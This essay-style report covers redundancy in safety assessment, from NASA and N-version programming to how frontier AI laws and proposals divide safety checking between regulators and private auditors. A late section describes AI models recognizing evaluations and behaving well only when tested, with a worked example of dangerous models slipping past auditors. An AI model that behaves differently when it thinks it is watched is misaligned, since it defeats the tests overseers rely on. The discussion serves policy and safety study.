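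A single assessor could also cut wrongful approvals to 1 per cent by raising its pass mark. If test scores are normally distributed, it would then refuse about 27 per cent of safe products, compared with 9.75 per cent for the pair. The pair does better because the second assessor brings new information. Averaging the two scores and applying a single pass mark would do better still, refusing only about 3.5 per cent of safe products. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that people never fully communicate what they know, and a score may leave out much of an assessor's doubt.

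### Redundancy at NASA

Political scientists had debated duplication in government since 1969, when Martin Landau argued that overlapping agencies could protect the public if one failed. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error, launching a shuttle that is going to fail and grounding one that would have flown safely. He applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Carpenter and Ting summarize this research as generally finding that checks in series reduce bad launches but increase needless delays, while parallel routes to approval do the reverse.

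Before the accident, NASA had shrunk or reorganized several of its safety and quality offices, apparently because it thought routine flights needed less of their work. Removing a check in series makes launches easier, which looks like an improvement until something goes wrong. In *Acceptable Risks*, Heimann later compared NASA with the FDA, which also had to avoid disasters without holding back progress when it handled new AIDS drugs.

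### Mistakes with a shared cause

These calculations assume that the assessors' mistakes are independent. Suppose that half of the hazards each assessor misses have a cause that affects both. Both assessors then miss 5 per cent of unsafe products because of the shared cause. Each misses another 5 per cent for reasons of its own, and both miss about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, by coincidence. In total, both assessors miss about 5.25 per cent of unsafe products, compared with 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent.

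The second assessor now prevents a little under half of the wrongful approvals, instead of nine tenths. A third assessor would barely help, because adding assessors with the same blind spot cannot bring the share of unsafe products approved below 5 per cent. Even if two assessors shared only a tenth of their misses, 1.8 per cent of unsafe products would pass both, nearly twice as many as with full independence.

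The second assessor may still refuse safe products for its own reasons. In the example with 1,000 products, requiring both approvals would then prevent about 24 wrongful approvals and add about 24 wrongful refusals. This benefits the public if a wrongful approval is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but has no net benefit if the two errors are equally bad.

Assessors most often share the developer's data, so if the developer leaves a result out of the file, as Boeing did with its 10-second simulator test, everyone who reads the file misses it. Assessors may also rely on the same tests, and so can miss the same danger. People trained the same way tend to look for the same faults, and two auditors who depend on the same client have the same reason to be lenient.

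Challenger's hardware had this weakness too. The joint that failed had a second rubber O-ring in case the first didn't seal, but the cold weather on the morning of the launch had stiffened both. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* names both rings in its account of the failure.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that programmers working separately would make unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, tested this assumption in 1984.

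In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed just under 1 per cent of the tests.

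At least two programs failed on the same test in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in about 127 tests. In two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program.

Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not on a computer that rounds its results. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Neither mistake came from the specification. A shared teacher doesn't explain them either, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers.

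A second program was still very useful. The published counts imply that an average program failed 702 times in a million tests, while an average pair failed together 13 times, so a second program caught about 98 per cent of the first one's failures. The usual assumption of independence was still badly wrong, since under it an average pair would have failed together less than once. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and they warned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others.

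Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli objected more broadly to assuming that separately written versions fail independently, arguing that no experiment could confirm this for software that must almost never fail.

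Human assessors who work in separate offices and trained separately can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. The 98 per cent figure is much less likely to apply to assessors. They probably share more of their mistakes than the student programmers did, because the students had no developer choosing what they saw and no client to please.

Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions of a program cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Extra AI reviewers are cheap too, but copies of one model share the same training, so ten copies may catch few errors that the first one misses.

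### Two lines of evidence for one claim

A safety case can also use two separate arguments for the same claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much this helps for software that has to act in an emergency. The claim is that the software fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One line of evidence is a long run of failure-free tests, and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

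The tests are useful only if the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and the proof is useful only if the specification describes what the software ought to do. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which the tests never reveal a failure if the first condition is not met, and the proof always succeeds if the second is not met.

In one of their examples, each line alone leaves a 12 per cent chance that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. The second line removes nearly two thirds of the doubt, but multiplying 0.12 by 0.12 would have given only 1.4 per cent.

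The benefit depends heavily on whether the two assumptions would fail together. In another example, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the proof succeeds, and 4,602 tests run without a failure. If the testers could recognize a failure even with a wrong specification, the remaining doubt is 0.022 per cent. If a wrong specification would always mislead the testers too, the same results leave a doubt of 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as much.

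Favourable evidence can even lower confidence in a claim. In a third example, confidence starts at 80 per cent and rises to 99.96 per cent after 10,006 tests without a failure. A successful proof then lowers it to 96.7 per cent, although the proof alone would have raised it from 80 to 96.6 per cent.

This happens because the example assumes that almost every program has some flaw, which an attempted proof against a correct specification would nearly always expose. A successful proof is surprising, and a wrong specification would explain it. The chance that the specification is wrong and the testers can't recognize failures rises from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent, and in that case the 10,006 tests give no evidence that the program works. Similarly, if an inspector finds no faults in a kind of building that nearly always has some, we might doubt the checklist, and then doubt everyone else who used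 it.

Littlewood and Wright suspect that some of the numbers behind this example are unrealistic, and they do not say whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, but in one case the tests raised it only from 67.018 to 67.025 per cent.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that several different arguments might also strengthen safety cases for AI. It examined an argument about the misuse of AI for hacking. Every claim in that argument has to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. A separate argument might make up for some of these doubts, provided it doesn't depend on the same tests.

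### When each assessor relies on the other

Assessors may also do worse work because they know someone else is checking. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies to give a task, and agencies that each choose how hard to work at it. In this model, several agencies can be less effective than one because each can leave the effort to the others.

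Suppose careful work lowers an assessor's chance of missing a hazard from 40 to 10 per cent. For every 100 unsafe products, a careful assessor working alone prevents 30 wrongful approvals that a careless one would have made. If a careful colleague also checks the products, the same care prevents only 3, because the colleague would have caught the other 27. With a careless colleague, it prevents 12. An assessor who would make the effort to prevent 30 mistakes but not 12 will therefore work carefully alone and carelessly in a pair. Two careless assessors let 16 per cent of unsafe products through, compared with 10 per cent for one careful assessor. If they share half of their misses, they let 24 per cent through.

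The incentive weakens only if assessors care about the final result and not about their own record. A regulator can counter this by holding each assessor responsible for every hazard it misses, even if the other catches it.

Ting also finds that redundancy can help a leader whose agencies have different aims from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and may be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency. A second assessor should therefore be most useful where the first depends on the developer for income, and least useful where the regulator's own staff did the first review.

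Developers may also relax if they know a second assessor will check their work. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues think that removing a hazard from the design is usually cheaper and more effective than adding another safeguard. The money a regulator would spend on a second review might therefore do more good if the developer spent it on making the product safer.

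### Designing the second review

The next table compares ways to organize a second review, again assuming that half of the products are safe. It also assumes that assessors share half of their mistakes of each kind when they use the same evidence and methods, and a tenth when they use different ones.

| Second review | Unsafe products that pass | Safe products refused | Extra reviews per 1,000 products |
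|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Same evidence and methods; both must approve | 5.25% | 7.4% | 525 |
| Different evidence and methods; both must approve | 1.8% | 9.3% | 525 |
| Different evidence and methods; blind opinions, with a third if they disagree | 3.3% | 1.1% | 1,125 |
| Same evidence and methods, for one approval in five | 9.05% | 5.5% | 105 |

The second assessor could get different evidence by buying the product on the open market or running new tests. This reduces reliance on the developer's data, the most common reason both assessors make the same mistake, but new tests can take months. Using different evidence also increases wrongful refusals, from 7.4 to 9.3 per cent in the table. When both assessors use the same unlucky test result, they refuse the same safe product, but when they use separate tests, an unlucky result in either one can lead to a refusal.

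If two assessors use different methods, one might test the product while the other examines its design. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers create this kind of diversity deliberately. They look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the design. A regulator could similarly list the ways the first assessor might be wrong and choose a second method that wouldn't fail for the same reasons. This would require two kinds of specialist, and their disagreements may take longer to settle because neither can easily check the other's work.

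Two assessors are less likely to follow each other if each records a verdict before seeing the other's. But if the second assessor receives only products that the first has approved, it knows the first verdict as soon as the file arrives. The second assessor therefore has to review refused products as well, which nearly doubles its work. The two can work at the same time, so this need not delay the decision unless they disagree and a third assessor has to review the product.

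The third opinion removes most of the wrongful refusals but lets through more unsafe products than requiring both approvals does. With the figures in the table, it is the better rule unless a wrongful approval is more than about five and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal. For products more dangerous than that, the regulator should require both approvals. The developer also has to answer more questions under either rule. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that overlapping agencies raised contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private projects (*Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*).

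Reassessing a random sample of approvals is much cheaper, and products outside the sample don't have to wait. It catches few mistakes directly, and wrongful approvals in the table fall by less than one percentage point. Its main benefits are that the first assessor never knows which decisions someone will check, as in Gujarat, and that the regulator learns how often that assessor is wrong. But if the second review uses the same evidence, it will miss mistakes the two reviews share and make the first assessor look more accurate than it is.

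Planted faults can reveal those shared mistakes. The regulator puts known faults into copies of a file or a test model and records which ones each assessor misses. If two assessors each miss 10 faults out of 100, we would expect about one miss in common by chance. If they have five in common, they probably share a blind spot, and the regulator can examine those five to identify it. This causes no wrongful refusals as long as the copies never enter the real decision, but it takes assessors' time away from real products. The faults also have to be as hard to find as real ones, or both assessors will score well and the regulator will learn little about the hazards they miss.

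## How frontier AI rules divide the work between states and auditors

Drug and aircraft regulators approve products that are meant to stay the same afterwards. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, change often and can do many things their developers never tested. Lawmakers have still borrowed heavily from how those older industries are regulated. The rules they have passed or proposed differ most in how much of the safety checking they leave to private auditors.

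### What carries over from drug approval

Drug approval works partly because the regulator knows what it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, and the law defines which molecules count as new. Carpenter and Ezell list other conditions that help. The regulator knows which companies are developing drugs and can see when they run trials. It is also hard to sell a drug in secret, partly because insurers pay only for recognized treatments. The likely harms are familiar too: many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability.

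AI models meet these conditions less well. Suppose a developer sells access to a model, a second company connects it to a payment system, and a bank uses the combined system to handle customers' complaints. A regulator would have to decide whether to approve the model, the combined system or the bank's use of it, and which of the three companies should apply.

Many of the possible harms are also so unfamiliar that nobody can sensibly estimate their probability. The approval rule *p > H/(H + B)* doesn't much help a regulator whose experts disagree widely about *p*, the probability that the product is safe, and *H*, the harm if it isn't. Harm from AI can also spread. A drug trial confines most of the danger to volunteers, but a model that gets out of control during a test could damage computers anywhere.

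This poor fit need not be permanent, because regulation created some of the conditions that make drug approval work. Officials can see drug trials partly because companies must register a drug before testing it on people. A law could similarly require AI developers to register their largest training runs. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in industries with few companies, and frontier AI has fairly few. They also note that a drug company behaves well with the regulator because it will soon need approval for its next product. AI developers release new models more often than drug companies release new drugs, so their incentive could be at least as strong.

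Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from milder kinds of AI regulation and waiting for better tests, rather than adopting drug-style approval straight away. Some of these tests now exist.

### Regulatory markets

The proposals for competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) resemble "regulatory markets", an idea proposed by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In such a market, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would meet it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose results fall short.

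A private regulator in this scheme has more power than an auditor, because it writes the rules as well as checking that companies follow them. Officials can let the regulator choose its methods, but they can judge it only by results they can observe. For example, a government could count data breaches at each regulator's clients, but it couldn't check a promise about the yearly chance of a mass-casualty disaster.

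California came close to trying a version of this. Early drafts of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state's attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each certifier would have submitted its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, then certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met its requirements.

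An early draft of the bill would have rewarded certified developers with a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The original defence would have gone further than *Riegel v. Medtronic*, because a private firm's certificate, rather than the FDA's approval, would have protected the maker. Legislators dropped both protections before the bill passed.

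### What California has made law

California began with a disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence, since acting too early might lock in bad rules and waiting might leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety measures but gives officials information to check their claims.

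Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 makes IVO a voluntary status for AI auditors with proven expertise. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before releasing a model. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the phrase unclear.

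The other law, AB 1405, requires auditors who do certain kinds of work to register with the state. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor from judging its own work or assigning anyone who was responsible for the matter at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so they can take a job with the developer as soon as it ends.

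The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the state's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and its deadline for opening the registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors doing the work still takes effect on 1 January 2029.

### Checking the company or testing the model

An "audit" can mean checking whether a company follows its own rules and the law, or testing whether a model is dangerous. An early draft of SB 813 defined an audit as a check on whether a model meets minimum requirements, including for safety and reliability. The final version and AB 1405 define it as a check on the company's "internal controls, processes, or systems". A group that only tests what a model can do may therefore not have to register.

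A compliance audit would find fault with a developer that promised to test its models every week and missed two weeks in a year. It would pass one that promised no regular tests and did none, although that developer probably knows less about its models. Compliance audits are still useful, because a company that ignores its safety plan is worrying whatever the plan contains. But they can't replace a decision about what the plan must contain.

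Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded a company that sells AI assurance, write in The Korea Times that the auditor must check whether the developer followed its own safety plan. They describe this as the first time an American government has required anyone outside an AI company to check its safety claims. The developer chooses the auditor, who must be competent and share no financial interest with the developer, but does not need a licence.

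### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act treats particular uses of AI differently from general-purpose models. It regulates uses classified as high-risk much as the EU regulates other products. A company that sells software for screening job applicants assesses its own product against the law's requirements. A maker of certain biometric systems needs a notified body if it hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. If the AI is part of a medical device that already needs a notified body, that body also checks the AI.

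No notified body approves a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT. If a model could pose serious risks on a large scale, the developer must assess and reduce them itself. The law presumes that a model could pose such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers must also send the European Commission a report on the model. They don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can fine them and require them to restrict or withdraw it.

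The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the problems get fixed. The one-page text sets no qualifications for the auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It suggests that governments might later turn these steps into law.

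| Existing rules | Who sets the standard? | Who examines? | Who decides on release? | Can a public body block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Mostly the developer, in its published framework | An auditor, if the developer wants one | Developer | No |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Mostly the developer, in its safety plan | An auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Not on the basis of the audit |
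| EU, high-risk uses | Lawmakers and standards bodies | The maker or, for some products, a notified body | Whoever did the assessment | Yes, if the product doesn't comply |
| EU, general-purpose models | Lawmakers, with a voluntary code | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Developer | Not in advance, but the Commission can act later |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Each company | An internal team, then an outside auditor | Developer | No |

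Only the EU's rules for high-risk uses amount to safety certification in advance, and for many of those uses makers certify their own systems. None of these rules requires a frontier developer to get an outsider's approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The US government took Claude Fable off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, which Congress hadn't written for that purpose.

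### California's plan for compulsory standards

California's Government Operations Agency went much further in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it produced that November with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended that the state set minimum standards for every AI company and that independent organizations test and verify models during training, development and use.

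The plan resembles regulatory markets in some ways. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures. The state could revoke their licences. But IVOs would have to give the state their unredacted findings, and the state would keep the power to act on them. The agency also suggested that officials might assign audits themselves, which would end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends on.

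Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly supports the plan, emphasizes that companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company couldn't prove this, a court could forbid it to develop its models further until it could. This comes closer to certification than anything now in force in the United States. But a finding that a company meets the standards would establish safety only if the standards are good enough.

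The state could also order a developer to shut down a model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, withdraw the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate what had gone wrong.

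These terms are much better than those Anthropic faced over Fable, and they resemble those of a British prohibition notice. But a judge may struggle to assess technical evidence within days, and the summaries of the plan mention no expert panel to help. A shutdown order also has no effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals, including requiring companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The proposals cover only catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination and job losses. Their authors argue that auditors who can test for catastrophe will make it easier to test for other harms later.

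None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. It could take effect immediately if it passed with a two-thirds majority, or sooner than usual if it passed in a special session. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the rules as limits on free speech, as an attempt to regulate beyond the state's borders, or, in the case of the shutdown power, as a denial of due process.

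### British and Australian proposals

Britain's respected AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation, but the country has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. It also doesn't settle what happens when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

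The House of Commons select committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This division of labour also best suits delegated assessment in other industries.

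Developers assured the MPs that they wouldn't release an unsafe model. But the committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own models meet them. Two companies could therefore honestly test equally dangerous models, and one could release its model while the other held its model back.

On 10 November, the Australian government promised legislation to set compulsory standards for frontier AI companies, which would have to admit independent evaluators and report incidents to a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the 46 recommendations that a parliamentary committee then published. The committee wants evaluators embedded in each company with "employee-like access". It also wants to stop regulators from using certain information that a company had to hand over to penalize that company, though they could still investigate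 independently. That should make companies more willing to report their mistakes, but it may also make some mistakes harder to punish.

| Proposals | Who would set the standard? | Who would examine? | Could a public body block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's November plan | The state | Licensed IVOs | Yes, by emergency order or through a court |
| UK committee | Ministers, for acceptable risk | Independent verifiers | Yes, before or after release |
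| Australian government | The government | Independent evaluators | Not yet clear |

Unlike California, Britain and Australia would mostly be regulating models developed abroad, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading ones. A British regulator could keep such a model out of Britain but couldn't easily inspect its training. The Australian committee suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then rely on other countries' assessments, much as Canada relied on the FAA's assessment of the 737 MAX.

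### How far an audit can be trusted

Audits with the same name can involve very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-3, the auditor would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organizationally impossible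 for now.

Auditors need more access at each higher level. Depending on the audit, they may have to interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, its training, how the company allocates computing power, and the company's records of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few of the auditors could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices. An AI system could also summarize material that the company won't show to outsiders, but then the auditors would have to trust the summary. METR and Redwood had this problem when they used an OpenAI model to read the messages of OpenAI agents.

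The 10-second simulator test missing from Boeing's file for the FAA shows why the levels matter. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed it too. An AAL-2 auditor might have found it by interviewing pilots or reading internal records, but only an AAL-4 audit could have given assurance that Boeing had withheld nothing important.

None of the American laws specifies anything like these levels. AB 1405 comes closest, because the auditor's report must describe any important gaps in its evidence and access. But the law requires the auditor to give this report only to the company, so a customer might learn that an audit took place without learning about those gaps.

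Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Nobody has yet measured how many more problems a deeper audit finds. A regulator could do so by planting the same faults at companies undergoing AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits and comparing how many each audit finds.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

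Few people could do this work today. The Malackowskis note that large accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators understand the models but mostly test them, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis think Illinois law bars evaluators with such relationships from doing the audits. That may overstate the law's reach, since the ban they describe covers shared financial interests, which a research relationship needn't involve. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organizations could form a team, which would let an accounting firm check the controls and an evaluator test the models.

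Governments also have too few experts to supervise the auditors. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Demand for audits is also growing. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations. If California, Illinois, Britain and Australia each required their own yearly audit of the six companies that signed the White House accord, auditors would have to complete 24 audits a year, or six if all four governments accepted the same ones. SB 813 requires the state to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. Sharing audits saves scarce expertise, but an auditor's mistake would then affect every government that accepted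 the audit. Governments could compromise by sharing the routine parts and each choosing one difficult question for its own experts.

Auditors also lack an agreed standard. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because there are no objective criteria for judging auditors. It warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and create distrust. Businesses have a reason to prefer no registry, but the warning is sensible because people may take registration as a sign of quality, even though AB 1405 requires the state to publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement.

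The Malackowskis reply that standards have always followed the first inspections. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, which was setting buildings on fire. The laboratory grew into the testing company UL. The comparison is encouraging for common AI failures, such as a chatbot that leaks private data. It is less helpful for catastrophes, because AI auditors must act before there are many to learn from, whereas electrical inspectors could learn from frequent fires.

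Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. SB 813 is more modest and sets up working groups to help identify standards, whose members include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but they may also favour standards their employers already meet.

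### Models that change after review

An audit of a frontier model can go out of date quickly because developers adjust the model and its surrounding software, and users find new ways to use them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, Anthropic released a more capable model about three months after METR received the company's revised report on Claude Opus 4.6. If audits were yearly, most of the models in use at any time could be newer than the last audit.

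Compliance audits are less affected by this, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend examining things that change slowly, such as safety culture, at regular intervals, reviewing a model again after a major update or serious incident, and monitoring fast-changing parts automatically. Each finding would include the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they no longer do. For example, a finding that a model can't break into a particular kind of network could lapse as soon as the developer gives the model new tools.

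Requiring a new audit after every improvement would bring AI closer to the practice for safety cases, which their authors must revise when the system changes. It would also make the certificate less useful to customers, who would have to keep checking whether it was still valid. And it would give developers a reason to describe improvements as minor, as Boeing did with MCAS.

### Models that recognize tests

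A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, now well over a year old, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models would behave dangerously in use, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models that don't recognize it. If none recognize it, 10 dangerous models pass along with the 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If 60 of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well, 64 dangerous models pass, and the chance rises to 6.6 per cent. A second evaluator running the same kind of test would lower it only to 6.3 per cent, because those 60 models would pass both tests.

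A more helpful method is to suppress some of the model's internal activity associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic's researchers did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. An outside auditor can repeat this only with access to the model's internal workings, which few evaluators get. Officials could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, but they would then discover a dangerous ability only after it had caused harm.

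### Models that never leave the company

Certification before release is based on the assumption that a product is harmless until it is sold. That is nearly true of a pill in a warehouse, but a company can run an AI model on its own computers for months before customers see it. In 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' ability to hack. A regulator that examined models only at release would have been too late to prevent these attacks.

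Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a company's internal use of its models, its security against theft and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its public products. The UK committee lists weak controls on internal use and training among the ten gaps in British safeguards. A law could also require certification before a company uses a model internally for certain purposes, such as writing the code that trains its successor. That would catch dangers earlier, but it would interrupt research that is mostly harmless, and inspectors would have to be present to know when the rule applied.

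Companies now decide for themselves when to delay work on a model for safety reasons. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. No regulator required the delay or had to agree that six weeks was long enough.

Under California's plan, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to internal use of AI systems for AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin considers this the most important proposal and worries that it will be left out of the final bill, because governor-elect Xavier Becerra didn't mention it when he welcomed the plan.

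A cap on computing power for AI research would be easier to check than most safety claims, since computing power can be counted. But the law would have to define AI research, and a company near its limit could relabel an experiment as product testing. To notice this, an auditor would need the records of individual computing jobs and enough expertise to tell what each one was for.
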